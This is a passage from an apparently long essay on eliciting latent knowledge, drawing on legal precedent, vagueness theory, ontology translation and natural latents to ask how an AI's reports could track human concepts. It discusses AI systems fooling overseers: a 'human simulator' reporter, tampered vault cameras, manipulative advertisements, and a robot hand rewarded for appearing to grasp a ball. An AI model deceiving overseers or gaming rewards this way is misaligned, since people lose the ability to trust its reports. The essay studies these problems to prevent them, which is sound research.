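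Chemistry does not seem to be enough to tell the diamond from the dog. A diamond's crystal structure is the same as its mirror image, while a mirrored dog's proteins would be different molecules. But a mirrored wooden table would also be made of different molecules, and it would still hold plates, though termites could probably no longer eat it.

A better objection is that the mirrored dog is partly a hidden-fact question. The dog cannot live on dog food, and most owners who learned this would agree that it was not healthy. An AI that told them would not need to rule on what "healthy" means. This weakens the example but doesn't defeat it, because the owner doesn't know to ask about food. Many other facts are true of a mirrored dog, including that its heart is on the other side and its fur lies the other way. To pick out the fact that matters, the AI needs to know what she wants from having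 a dog.

It also does not help to tell the AI to stop, or to answer "ambiguous", when a case becomes too strange, because every new position of the diamond is strange in some respect. The AI would have to recognise which cases would make people revise their concepts if they understood them, and that again requires knowing what people care about.

### Where the information could come from

Critics of the argument have suggested that the information was in the training set from the start. A reporter that learns from its own answers gains no new evidence, since those answers already follow from the original labels and the learner's initial assumptions. If repetition did lead to the whole concept, it would be like a long proof that brings out what a few axioms already implied. This comparison removes the apparent paradox, but it doesn't show that labels on easy factual cases imply the whole concept,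 which is what people who find the result incredible doubt.

However, the labels may not be the AI's only source of knowledge about human values. A predictor trained on human writing has processed plenty of text about what people want from their dogs. Safe extension would still require knowledge of values, but the AI might have acquired that knowledge without anyone setting out to teach it.

Other critics say the puzzle comes from treating a reporter's guesses as equal to the original labels. Suppose each extension has a 99% chance of being right if all the earlier ones are right. The chance that all *n* extensions in a chain are right is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 extensions and less than 1% for 500. An AI that kept track of this would become less confident as it moved away from the easy cases and would never claim to have the whole concept.

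Developers could try to restore the lost confidence by training several reporters on different sensors, such as cameras and microphones, and accepting a "yes" only when all of them agreed. If two reporters each gave a false "yes" once in a hundred times, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in ten thousand. But their errors would not be independent, because the same people would have labelled both sets of data. If those people had never heard of handed molecules, neither reporter would have learned to detect them. Confidence should also fall as cases get further from the familiar ones, but that distance is hard to judge. Reflecting a dog in a mirror, for example, looks like a smaller change than driving it to another city.

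Another reply is that people often learn each other's concepts from very few examples, and can usually tell when someone else has understood. But people bring to the examples some idea of what others care about, as the boy who copied his father in church did. If engineers could copy a person's brain into a computer, the copy could probably extend "diamond" to new physics in a way that the person's friends would accept. The friends would trust the copy because it wanted the same things as they did. Quick learning among people therefore supports the opponent's premise about shared concepts, and it is reassuring about an AI only to the extent that the AI resembles a person in the relevant ways.

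The most damaging reply is that the argument's conclusion covers cases outside the set *C*. At the start, *C* contains only cases in which the question has a true answer, but by the end the reporter is supposed to extend human concepts to situations where people have not yet settled how they apply. If *C* contains only questions about hidden facts, a successful process would find a great many of those facts, which would be remarkable but would not involve making people's choices for them. If *C* also includes indeterminate questions, the safety guarantee makes no sense for them, because there is no true answer for the reporter to get wrong. The argument about values survives this reply better than the argument about repetition, because the paragliding organisers still have to make a choice that no number of facts about licences could settle.

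Courts also extend concepts one case at a time, and this is easy to explain because they get new information at every step. A judge who weighs play against quiet first hears from people who care about each, and the next court can draw on that judgement as well as the earlier ones. A reporter trained on its own answers would be more like a judge who decided case after case without hearing new arguments and treated every guess as binding.

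Developers could copy the courts more closely by asking people to rule on each new case before adding it to the training set. This would work for the diamond that a machine took apart and rebuilt overnight, since its owner can understand what happened and decide whether to still call it the same stone. With a messy mismatch, people would have to rule on the reporter's description of the case. If the reporter were a human simulator, people might extend their concepts to cover an event that never happened.

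## The case for leaving hard cases undecided

Asking people to rule on a strange case makes sense only if the case has to be decided. Suppose a machine rebuilt a diamond overnight. As long as the owner knows about the machine, she may never need to decide whether it is the same stone. Christiano and colleagues take roughly this view of borderline cases in general. They want an AI that answers straightforward questions honestly, and they are content to leave most of the strange ones open.

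### Why plain questions might be enough

Narrow elicitation leaves out border cases partly because the known ways of training a reporter can already fail on clear-cut questions, and harder questions can wait until those are handled reliably. Christiano and colleagues also think there is a good chance that answers to clear-cut questions would be enough for people to deploy a powerful AI safely.

Their reason is that the AI does not have to know what people ultimately want. If it keeps them safe and leaves them room to grow wiser, they can work out the difficult questions later. It does have to know whether people are alive, healthy and happy, but these questions are easy in a future that is going well. If it has become unclear whether the residents of a town are alive, something has already gone wrong, and the AI should have chosen a different plan long before anyone needed a better definition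 of "alive". A judge can't avoid hard cases this way, because the child is already at the park gate with a toy car and needs a ruling.

The claim is too strong as a general rule. Ventilators have made it unclear whether some hospital patients are alive, because their hearts keep beating after their brains have stopped working, yet few people conclude that hospitals should get rid of ventilators. A weaker version is more plausible: a plan that makes it unclear whether most people are alive is a bad plan, whatever the right definition of "alive" turns out to be. Even under this version, people who want a radically different body or mind would have to wait.

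### Asking what happened instead

When it is unclear whether a word applies, Christiano and colleagues suggest asking why the situation looks the way it does. People who watch a predicted future assume a simple story in which the AI met everyone's needs, they went on living normal lives, and working cameras recorded them. The reporter must distinguish this story from others that would produce the same footage. The camera might be pointing at a moving picture, the people on screen might be machines or actors, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. In each case, the footage looks normal only because someone made it look that way. The reporter need not explain how they did it, and could even attribute the footage to chance, as long as it did not confirm the ordinary story.

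Suppose an AI models the world as constantly changing fields, so that nothing in its model stays the same from one moment to the next. If a person asks whether a chair is the one she was sitting on a minute ago, and nobody has touched it, the AI should still say yes, because for her that fact explains why the chair looks the same. If someone has replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, it looks the same because they chose matching pieces. The ship of Theseus is an ancient puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced until none of the originals is left. The AI can explain that shipwrights picked similar planks and leave open whether it is the same ship.

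In another example, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI's model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should agree that miasma was present if they caught flu, because the pattern that people use the word to explain has a real cause, but not if someone poisoned them. Christiano and colleagues would not count a mistake here against a reporter, since the theory of miasma is too crude to support clear statements. They are probably right to be lenient, because the answer "Yes, there was miasma" correctly rules out poisoning but might also lead the host to burn incense instead of keeping her sick guests at home.

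They also imagine asking an AI to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. Nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so the reporter can leave open whether this object is one. An ordinary strawberry, however, descends from plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual, and nobody doubts that those were strawberry plants. The manufactured object has no such ancestry. If someone asked why it looks like a strawberry, the reporter would have to answer that its atoms came together by chance, or that something happened which the questioner would not understand. From either answer, the questioner could tell that the object was not an ordinary strawberry.

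Each of these cases replaces a question about a word with a question about what happened. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* tries to turn a similar idea into a method by searching a model for the "reason" behind particular correlations in its output. Its example is looking for gliders in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Gliders are small patterns that travel across the grid. The researchers expect the same reasoning to apply to finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum fields.

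### Lenient marking and wiser successors

Ordinary training works against this approach, because it rewards a reporter for giving exactly the answer that the labeller gave, even when another answer would have been just as reasonable. Christiano and colleagues propose a more forgiving loss. For each answer *A*, the trainers generate an alternative *A*′ and compare the two:

loss(*A*) = 1 if *A* is unambiguously worse than *A*′, and 0 otherwise.

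Suppose the trainers know about the machine that rebuilt the diamond. "It is the same diamond" and "It is a copy" would both score 0, because neither is clearly worse. "Nothing happened to it last night" would score 1 when compared with an answer that mentioned the machine.

Under this rule, the human simulator gains nothing by copying labellers' arbitrary choices. This removes one of the direct translator's disadvantages but gives it no advantage, and it still loses if the trainers are confident and wrong. Christiano and colleagues would therefore train another AI to point out how a judgement might be mistaken, so that the trainers would often withhold judgement. They think the remaining judgements would have to be extremely reliable, perhaps with one error in a billion, but do not consider that level of confidence extraordinary. The trainers would also need to treat "ambiguous" as unambiguously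 worse than the right answer in a clear case. Otherwise a reporter could avoid every penalty by always answering "ambiguous".

The deep questions remain, such as whether some alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues hope to leave these to future people, through a chain of choices that the AI predicts. Someone today considers the people she might hand over to, most of them possible versions of herself tomorrow, and picks the one whose decisions she would trust most. For example, if the AI locks the door, she may have eaten by tomorrow, and if it doesn't, she may have missed a meal. Other things being equal, she prefers to hand over to the version who has eaten. Call the person she picks *H*₁. *H*₁ picks *H*₂ in the same way, *H*₂ picks *H*₃, and so on for a long time. The AI then takes the action that it predicts the last person would like best.

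Each person in the chain mainly considers what has happened to the next one, so nobody has to judge the distant future directly. The AI needs to keep people safe and gather resources and influence that they can use once they have made up their minds, but it doesn't have to predict what the last person will think about alien life. Earlier people defer to later ones, which is the reverse of precedent, where earlier courts bind later ones. Deferring in this way therefore follows Hart's warning against deciding cases before anyone knows what they will involve.

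The scheme depends on people being fairly easy to keep safe in the meantime and accepting an AI that mostly waits for them to decide. Small mistakes could also add up along the chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, because their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. But in ordinary life nobody searches through millions of possible futures for the one in which people are easiest to please. To remove the incentive for such a search, Christiano and colleagues would have the people in one possible future evaluate a different one, though they admit that serious complications remain.

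### "Ambiguous" as an answer

Some people in the debate over ELK have argued that a concept need not have a true boundary running through every possible case. "The diamond is in the vault" might be a partial function, which gives an output for some inputs and none for others. It would be "yes" for an untouched diamond, "no" for a stolen one, and undefined for the rebuilt one. A reporter would then need to recognise the easy cases, solve some hard but unambiguous ones, and answer "ambiguous" to the rest, whereas the argument about extending a concept one case at a time ended with a reporter that could classify everything.

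An AI could act on such a reporter by carrying out only the plans that get a "yes". It could protect the diamond without deciding the case of the rebuilt diamond, because in many plans nobody takes the diamond apart. Similarly, making sure that nobody is burning in a volcano does not require a theory that sorts every arrangement of molecules into persons and non-persons. The AI can aim for a future in which nothing that might be a person is near the volcano.

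Wrongly approving a bad plan is much worse than failing to approve a good one. If the reporter answers "ambiguous" about a good plan, the AI can usually find another. If it answers "yes" about a bad one, the owner may lose her diamond. This danger grows with the number of plans the AI searches. If a reporter wrongly approves one bad plan in 100,000, and the AI considers ten million bad plans, about a hundred will pass. The reporter can therefore answer "ambiguous" about many good plans, as long as it almost never answers "yes" about a bad one.

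In *When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga propose that AI systems answering legal questions should give definite answers only where the law is clear. In their example, a research group uses an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge to collect marine genetic material on both sides of the boundary of a country's waters, and three overlapping treaties might apply. The treaties clearly require notice before collection, so the system should give a definite answer on that point. They leave it unclear how far the group must share its benefits with the community, so the system should set out the competing obligations without choosing between them. It should also warn the user that it may have missed something.

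They insist that the conflict between the treaties differs from a gap in the model's knowledge, because more data would not resolve it. Similarly, more data could settle a question about a hidden fact but not an indeterminate one. The warning about omissions is also needed, because when four language models searched 377 provisions for those relevant to 15 legal questions, the best found only 53% of the relevant ones.

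When the law is unsettled, a language model left to itself tends to pick one reading and present it confidently, so Nanda and colleagues do not rely on the model to notice the problem. Legal experts have already annotated each provision with who owes what to whom, and the system can find conflicts by comparing these annotations. Nobody can annotate the SmartVault's predictor in this way, at least until someone solves the translation problem.

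### The judge's duty to decide

Judges in ordinary courts usually can't leave a case undecided. Article 4 of the French Civil Code, reproduced from the official 1804 edition in Criminocorpus' *Le code civil* (2024), lets the authorities prosecute a judge who refuses to decide on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. *Les institutions judiciaires*, a French textbook, gives the modern penalty for a judge who persists after a warning as a fine of 7,500 euros and a ban from public office for between five and twenty years. Article 5 forbids judges to lay down general rules, so a French judge must decide whether this child may bring in this toy car without making a rule for toy cars in general.

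Courts have ways of dealing with doubt about facts. In a criminal trial, for example, a judge can acquit because the evidence is too weak. But an acquittal still decides the case and frees the defendant.

*The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (Endicott, 1997) gives a reason for judges to decide cases even when the law does not. Endicott's example is an Ontario regulation that prohibited taking bullfrogs in the Ottawa area unless the tibia, a leg bone, was at least five centimetres long. A curved tibia might measure four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape. On what Endicott calls the standard view, courts have two basic duties, to give effect to the law and to treat like cases alike. He argues that courts cannot always fulfil either duty, because vague laws have no definite requirement in some cases. He concludes that resolving disputes is an important duty in its own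 right. A hunter whose frog has a curved tibia needs to know whether he will be punished, even if the regulation gives no answer.

If Endicott is right, judges decide hard cases partly because the people in a dispute need it to end, which has little to do with discovering what a word means. When an AI reports on a diamond, there may be no dispute to end, so it can leave undecided whether the word applies. This weakens the case for copying the courts, since an AI that imitated judges too closely would decide cases that nobody needed decided.

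International law has an example of a court leaving the answer open, which lawyers call a *non liquet* (Latin for "it is not clear"). In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion for the United Nations General Assembly, the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but it could not conclude definitively whether it would be legal for a state whose survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on the paragraph containing both findings, and the president's casting vote carried it. According to *The 1996 Nuclear Weapons Advisory Opinion and Non Liquet in International Law* (2008), the opinion revived an old argument about whether international law is complete.

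Judge Rosalyn Higgins, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, regretted the outcome and reminded the International Court of Justice that *non liquet* was no part of its jurisprudence. She argued that broad principles always leave questions open, and that when two of them conflict, a judge must choose between them and give reasons. Judge Vereshchetin defended the outcome because the opinion was advisory. The General Assembly had not asked the judges to settle an actual dispute, so he thought they should state the law as they found it, without filling its gaps. A reporter is more like Vereshchetin's adviser than Higgins's judge, because its main job is to inform the people who will decide.

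The judges also disagreed about what followed from the answer. Judge Guillaume thought that if the law was silent, states remained free to act as they chose. President Bedjaoui, who had cast the deciding vote, insisted that the opinion did not open the way to recognising nuclear weapons as lawful. Developers would face the same problem with a reporter that answered "ambiguous". An AI that carries out only plans that get a "yes" would treat "ambiguous" as a refusal, as Bedjaoui would, but an impatient owner might prefer Guillaume's reading, which would let the AI go ahead.

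### Knowing when to hold back

A reporter can answer "ambiguous" only if it can detect that a case lies at the edge of a human concept, which requires first locating that concept in the predictor's world model. Asking what happened also requires translation. In a model made of fields, a chair undergoes many changes every second, so the reporter has to identify which of them people would count as something happening to the chair. Leaving hard cases undecided therefore reduces the number of rulings an AI must make, but it doesn't make the plain cases easier to translate.

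Endicott points out that phrases like "clear case" and "borderline case" are themselves vague, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. If a machine replaces one atom of a diamond, the result is surely the same diamond. If it replaces all of them, people may disagree. Nobody can name the atom at which the reporter should switch from "yes" to "ambiguous". This probably matters less to an AI than to a judge, because the AI can often stay well away from doubtful cases, while the judge has to take cases as they arrive.

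Cases that only look clear are more dangerous. The mirrored dog, for example, passes every familiar test of health. Asking what happened to it helps, because the usual explanation, that an ordinary dog had an ordinary night, is false, and an honest reporter would not give it. But the same check would raise an alarm about a patient whose new medicine worked in a way that no doctor understood. An AI that insisted on familiar explanations would therefore reject new cures, and to make exceptions it would need to know which unfamiliar changes people would welcome.

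The check also fails where people have no explanation to compare with the truth. Christiano and colleagues imagine that Alice asks Bob for a random number and he picks seven. If tiny machines in his brain nudged him towards seven, the reporter might still attribute his choice to chance, because Alice never had a more detailed explanation. A brilliant marketer could exploit this by choosing a ten-second advertisement that led a viewer, five years later, to devote her life to making paperclips, with nothing along the way that she would recognise as interference.

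Christiano and colleagues place such subtle manipulation outside the scope of narrow elicitation and suggest a separate defence. Before watching, the viewer has no strong preference among thousands of possible advertisements, and almost none of them would make her interested in paperclips. The AI could therefore discount the one future in which she became interested. However, rare outcomes aren't always caused by manipulation. If people could think clearly in only one mixture of gases and slowly went mad in all the others, the same reasoning would treat madness as normal. Christiano and colleagues would therefore add a presumption in favour of conditions like those to which humans are adapted, and they describe the whole defence as their current best guess.

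Some decisions also can't wait. Suppose a fire is approaching the vault, and the only way to save the diamond is for a machine to take it apart and rebuild it somewhere else. The reporter labels that plan "ambiguous", but if the AI does nothing, the diamond will burn. An AI that treats "ambiguous" as "no" has no basis for choosing the rebuilt diamond over the burnt one. It needs at least a ranking of the unclear outcomes, which is already a kind of ruling, and the owner may not be reachable in time to provide one.

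If the machine does save the stone, she might claim on her insurance for the loss of the original, and the insurer might reply that she still has it. The reporter could describe exactly what the machine did and leave open whether the original was lost, because a court would have to decide the claim.

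## When one world model can express another's concepts

To decide whether the owner of the rebuilt diamond had lost the original, a court would look for earlier insurance claims like hers. Those claims would help only if the judge could describe her claim in the same terms. Lawyers rarely notice this requirement because they nearly always meet it, but an AI with a different ontology might not meet it.

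### A shared list of factors

The philosopher John Horty, drawing on work by Grant Lamond, developed the reason model, a formal account of how precedents bind later courts. Mullins (2026) restates it in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*. In the model, a case consists of a set of factors, the reason the court gave, and the outcome. A factor is a legally significant fact that favours one side, and the court's reason consists of some or all of the factors that favoured the winner.

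Suppose a company sues a rival for copying a trade secret. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) lists typical factors for such a case. The company took security measures to keep the secret, which favours the plaintiff (*p*₁), but anyone could have reverse-engineered the product, which favours the defendant (*d*₁). The court finds for the plaintiff because of the security measures, and thereby ranks one reason above the other:

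{*d*₁} < {*p*₁}

If another company sues on the same two facts, the defendant could win only because of *d*₁. That decision would imply {*p*₁} < {*d*₁}, which contradicts the first ruling, so the court must find for the plaintiff. But suppose the new plaintiff had also told outsiders the secret (*d*₂). No court has yet compared *p*₁ with *d*₂, so this court may either find for the defendant because of *d*₂ or follow the earlier decision. The rankings remain consistent either way.

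Even a court that is free to depart from a precedent is limited in the reasons it can give. In Mullins's example, a court has let an airline refuse a passenger's pet crocodile because it was a safety or hygiene risk, even though it was on a leash or in a cage. An airline then refuses a passenger's assistance dog, which is also a risk and also on a leash. The court may rule for the passenger because the dog assists her, but not because it is on a leash, since the court in the crocodile case already decided that the risk outweighed the leash.

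The stated reason also affects which later cases a precedent binds. Suppose that the first company's rival had obtained the secret by deceiving it (*p*₂), but the court relied only on the security measures. Under the reason model, the decision binds a later court that faces just *p*₁ and *d*₁. Under a related account, the result model, it doesn't, because a precedent binds only when the new case is at least as strong for the winning side, whatever the court's reason was, and this case lacks *p*₂. A trainer's bare "yes" to a video of the vault is a result without a reason, so it would settle fewer new cases than a judge's opinion, even if the trainer and the AI shared every factor.

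Both models take the factors as given, so somebody has to work out beforehand which factors a case contains. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes the factors in CATO, a program that argues about trade secrets, as stereotypical patterns of fact that give a reason to find for one party. Recognising a pattern can take judgement. A company may have taken enough precautions that a lack of security doesn't count against it, but too few for them to count in its favour. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty extend the reason model so that precedents can govern these judgements too. An earlier ruling that a locked door was a security measure could then guide the next court, though both courts would still have to recognise a locked door.

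Suppose a court received a case in the AI's own representation, which might be field values or a web of correlations. The court would find no *p*₁, *d*₁ or *d*₂ in it. None of the earlier rankings would apply, so either outcome would be consistent with every precedent.

A description that contained the familiar factors and thousands of unfamiliar ones would cause a different problem. A court can depart from a precedent if the new case has even one additional factor favoring the side that lost. An AI that counted every difference it could detect as a factor could therefore distinguish any precedent. To follow precedent, the AI has to know which differences people would ignore, as well as which facts they would count.

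### Carrying a goal into a new model

An AI that lacks the courts' factors might be able to translate its own description into them. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied a similar problem for an AI's goals. He imagines an agent that has been taught classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that may not refer to atoms, and its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

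The agent's programmers could avoid the crisis by defining its goal in terms of sensor readings, which both models share. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmers care about what happens in the world, and the agent might manipulate whatever produces the readings. The SmartVault's cameras could be manipulated in the same way.

He proposes a map from the new states to the old ones. Let *O*₀ be the old ontology, *O*₁ the new one, and *U* the utility function, which gives each old state a number for how desirable it is. If *φ* maps each state in *O*₁ to a state in *O*₀, the agent can value a new state *s* at *U*(*φ*(*s*)). The map can also assign probabilities to several old states for each new one, and the agent then averages the old states' values, weighted by those probabilities.

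To choose *φ*, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps between the models, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. A computer searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

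De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table gives the best map from ten runs of the search. The last column applies the same map to a goal de Blanc did not consider, standing in the second cell from the left.

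| New cell | Old cell | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with almost equal probability | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's own goal, the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. For the other goal, the new middle cell is worth about half as much as the second cell, though nobody decided that it should be. If the programmers chose the second cell because it had a power socket, the middle cell is probably worth nothing. A judge would ask why they chose it, but the map can't reflect their reason because it depends only on how the two models behave.

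De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. Even for a corridor of five cells, the search found several solutions that no small change could improve.

### What two models must agree on

Christiano and colleagues could not explain why anyone should expect there to be a translation from an AI's world model into human concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that such a translation must exist under certain conditions.

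They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Each model contains latent variables, or latents, which are quantities that the agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Call Alice's latent *A*, Bob's latent *B*, and two things they can both observe *X*₁ and *X*₂. The theorem uses three conditions:

- Agreement on observables: both models give the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
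- Mediation: an agent's latent accounts for the whole connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂, so that they are independent once its value is known. For Alice, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *A*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *A*) *P*(*X*₂ | *A*), and the same holds for Bob with *B*.
- Redundancy: either observable is enough by itself to work out Alice's latent, so *A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. They prove that if the agents agree on the observables and Alice's latent *A* is natural, then *A* is a function of any mediating latent *B* that Bob uses, so anyone who knew the value of *B* could in principle calculate *A*.

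The temperature of a gas is an example. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The temperature is redundant because Alice can estimate it very accurately from either chunk. It also mediates, because once she knows it, she learns almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of the other. Bob may have no concept of temperature, but if his latents explain how the two chunks are related, they must contain the information about temperature.

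To see why, treat the example as exact and suppose that some value of Bob's latent allowed a temperature of either 20 or 30 degrees. Given that value, the first chunk would sometimes indicate 20 degrees and the second would sometimes indicate 30. Because Bob's latent mediates, these two events are independent, so they would sometimes happen together. But redundancy means the chunks always indicate the same temperature, so Bob's latent must determine it.

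No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob's latent might be *X*₁ itself, which satisfies mediation trivially because *X*₁ can't vary once its value is known. For *A* to be a function of that latent, *X*₁ alone must determine *A*. Bob could equally have used *X*₂, so *X*₂ alone must determine *A* too, and these two requirements together are redundancy. A concept that isn't redundant might still be translatable into a particular Bob's terms, but Alice would have to know more about him to be sure.

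Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, but Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds approximately when the errors are small. For two observables, if Bob's latent falls short of mediation by *ε*ₘ bits and Alice's falls short of redundancy by *ε*ᵣ bits, then knowing *B* leaves at most *ε*ₘ + 2*ε*ᵣ bits of uncertainty about *A*.

The worked example is a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly and *ε*ₘ is 0. The second batch nearly always shows which side won in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The bias therefore determines the winning side to within about 0.12 bits, where 1 bit would mean complete uncertainty. A more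 careful calculation roughly halves this bound.

The coin also shows that translation may work in only one direction. Someone who knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time can be almost sure that heads will win, but nobody can recover the 70% from knowing only that heads won. The winning side is redundant, but it does not mediate, because the two batches remain related even when the winning side is known. Similarly, an AI with finer concepts than ours might be able to express our concepts even if we could not express its concepts.

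The theory of condensation reaches a similar conclusion. *Elementary Condensation* summarises it as saying that any two agents who divide up a body of data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. *Condensation and Relevance* points out that this theory also assumes the agents already share a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. Both theories therefore require less common ground than precedent does. Two courts must share a list of facts and agree on which side each fact favours, while Alice and Bob need only make the same predictions about a couple of observables.

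### Where the guarantee runs out

The theorem addresses whether a translation exists but not how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell say the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, over which parts of the world. In the SmartVault example, proving that the direct translator exists would be encouraging, but the human simulator would also exist, and training could still produce that instead.

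It is also unclear which observables to use for the vault. Redundancy requires each observable to reveal the latent by itself, so if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the footage from two cameras, a natural latent over them must be something that either camera would show. If a thief puts the same picture of a diamond in front of both cameras, the footage reveals what is in the picture but not the theft, so the theft is not a natural latent.

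Developers could instead choose observables beyond the cameras, such as the state of the pedestal and the contents of the thief's bag. People and the AI would then have to make the same predictions about those. But a superhuman AI is useful because its predictions are better than people's, and therefore different. The theorem requires agreement only about the two observables, so it might cover much of ordinary life, but it offers no guarantee for a mirrored dog that people expect to thrive and the AI expects to starve.

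Near agreement between two agents' predictions may not guarantee that one can express the other's concepts either. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million-bit message. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each assigns the other's theory a probability of about one in a quadrillion, so their predictions are roughly 50 bits apart. But their natural latents differ by a million bits, because the first agent's is the message and the second agent's is empty.

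The example is less alarming than it first looks. Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but two agents who give each other's theories such long odds hardly agree in any ordinary sense. Constructing the latents differently also brings the agents much closer together, although the general bound on their disagreement gets worse as the number of variables grows. Still, the example rules out the simplest hope, that a small distance between predictions always means a small difference between concepts.

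Many human concepts might also fail the conditions. Two observables have an exact natural latent only if some relation always holds between them and they are independent once its value is known. "Mother" used to nearly meet the redundancy condition, since a doctor who saw the birth and a neighbour who saw the child grow up would nearly always have named the same woman. With surrogacy, they could name different women. Hard cases often arise when signs that used to occur together no longer do.

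A small average error can hide such cases. In the coin example, the average uncertainty of 0.058 bits comes mostly from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of a half. These are about 6% of the possible coins, but for them the winning side is almost unpredictable, with an uncertainty of nearly a full bit. A translation of "mother" or "diamond" could likewise have a very small average error and still be almost useless in the few cases that people would take to court.

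Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that different neural networks converge on similar concepts. But that evidence can only support expectations about systems like those researchers have examined.

### Newton's two masses

Even people who understand both theories completely may find more than one good translation between them. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) that this is true of Newton's word "mass". Newton held that a body's mass is the same for every observer, and that its momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity. In Einstein's theory of relativity, no single quantity satisfies both principles. A body has a rest mass *m*₀, which is the same for every observer, and a relativistic mass, which gives the momentum when multiplied by the velocity *v*:

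*m* = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *c* is the speed of light. At 60% of that speed, a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. At the speed of an airliner, the two masses differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newton never had a reason to choose between them. Field concluded that Newton's word "mass" referred partly to each.

Physicists now usually reserve "mass" for the rest mass and write the formula for momentum to suit. This convention is sensible, but it came centuries after Newton, whose use of the word had not settled which kind of mass it meant. The convention is like a judge's ruling on the toy car in that respect. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is compatible with Field's argument because it covers only the predictions on which the old and new theories agree. They agree about slow bodies, for which the two kinds of mass are practically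 the same.

Field also suggested how to assess what people said before the distinction existed. A sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and neither true nor false otherwise. "A parked lorry has more mass than a parked bicycle" is true. "A body keeps the same mass as it speeds up" is neither, because it is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass.

A proposal from the debate over ELK applies much the same rule to a reporter. People long used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, without knowing that they were different. Suppose that at that time an AI turned the jadeite in a woman's vault into nephrite, and she asked whether her jade was still there. "Yes" would be correct in her language, but she might care about the change if she could understand it. The proposed reporter works out the answer for each way people might later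 refine the concept. If the answers differ, it warns her that something has happened that her words can't express.

The reporter would have to identify which refinements people would care about to keep such warnings rare, just as it would before answering "ambiguous". People would probably get more warnings as the AI's knowledge went further beyond theirs, and an owner who received one with every answer would soon ignore them.

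### Maps that fit anything

Both translations in Field's case are good, but another argument in the debate over ELK is that there may be a vast number of bad translations that look perfect. In logic, whether a sentence is true depends on what its words refer to, so anyone free to choose the meanings of the words can make many false sentences true. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation. Training a reporter resembles searching for an interpretation of the predictor that makes all the trainers' answers true.

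Suppose the trainers label 20 videos, and each video puts the predictor into a different internal state. A map with no constraints can assign "yes" or "no" to each state separately, so it can match any of the 2²⁰ (more than a million) possible sets of labels, even one chosen by tossing coins. A perfect score would therefore be no evidence that the map had found the predictor's representation of a diamond rather than of something else, such as eggs.

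Unlike the human simulator, this kind of reporter uses the predictor's internal state, but it interprets that state in whatever way makes the trainers right.

More labels help rule out variables that match by coincidence. If a predictor had ten million unrelated yes-or-no variables, each as likely to be "yes" as "no", about ten would match 20 labels by luck. With 30 labels, the chance that any would match is only about 1%. But more labels don't rule out a variable that tracks whatever the trainers rely on, such as how the vault looks on the screen.

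Developers can also restrict the map. De Blanc's map has to preserve what each model predicts about the results of actions. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider linear maps, which calculate each human feature as a weighted sum of the AI's features. One of their examples is an earlier experiment in which an AI had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The people who watched the video sometimes rewarded the AI for holding the hand in front of the ball, because from their angle the hand seemed to have grasped it. If developers knew what those people believed, they could credit the reward to grasping the ball, as the people intended.

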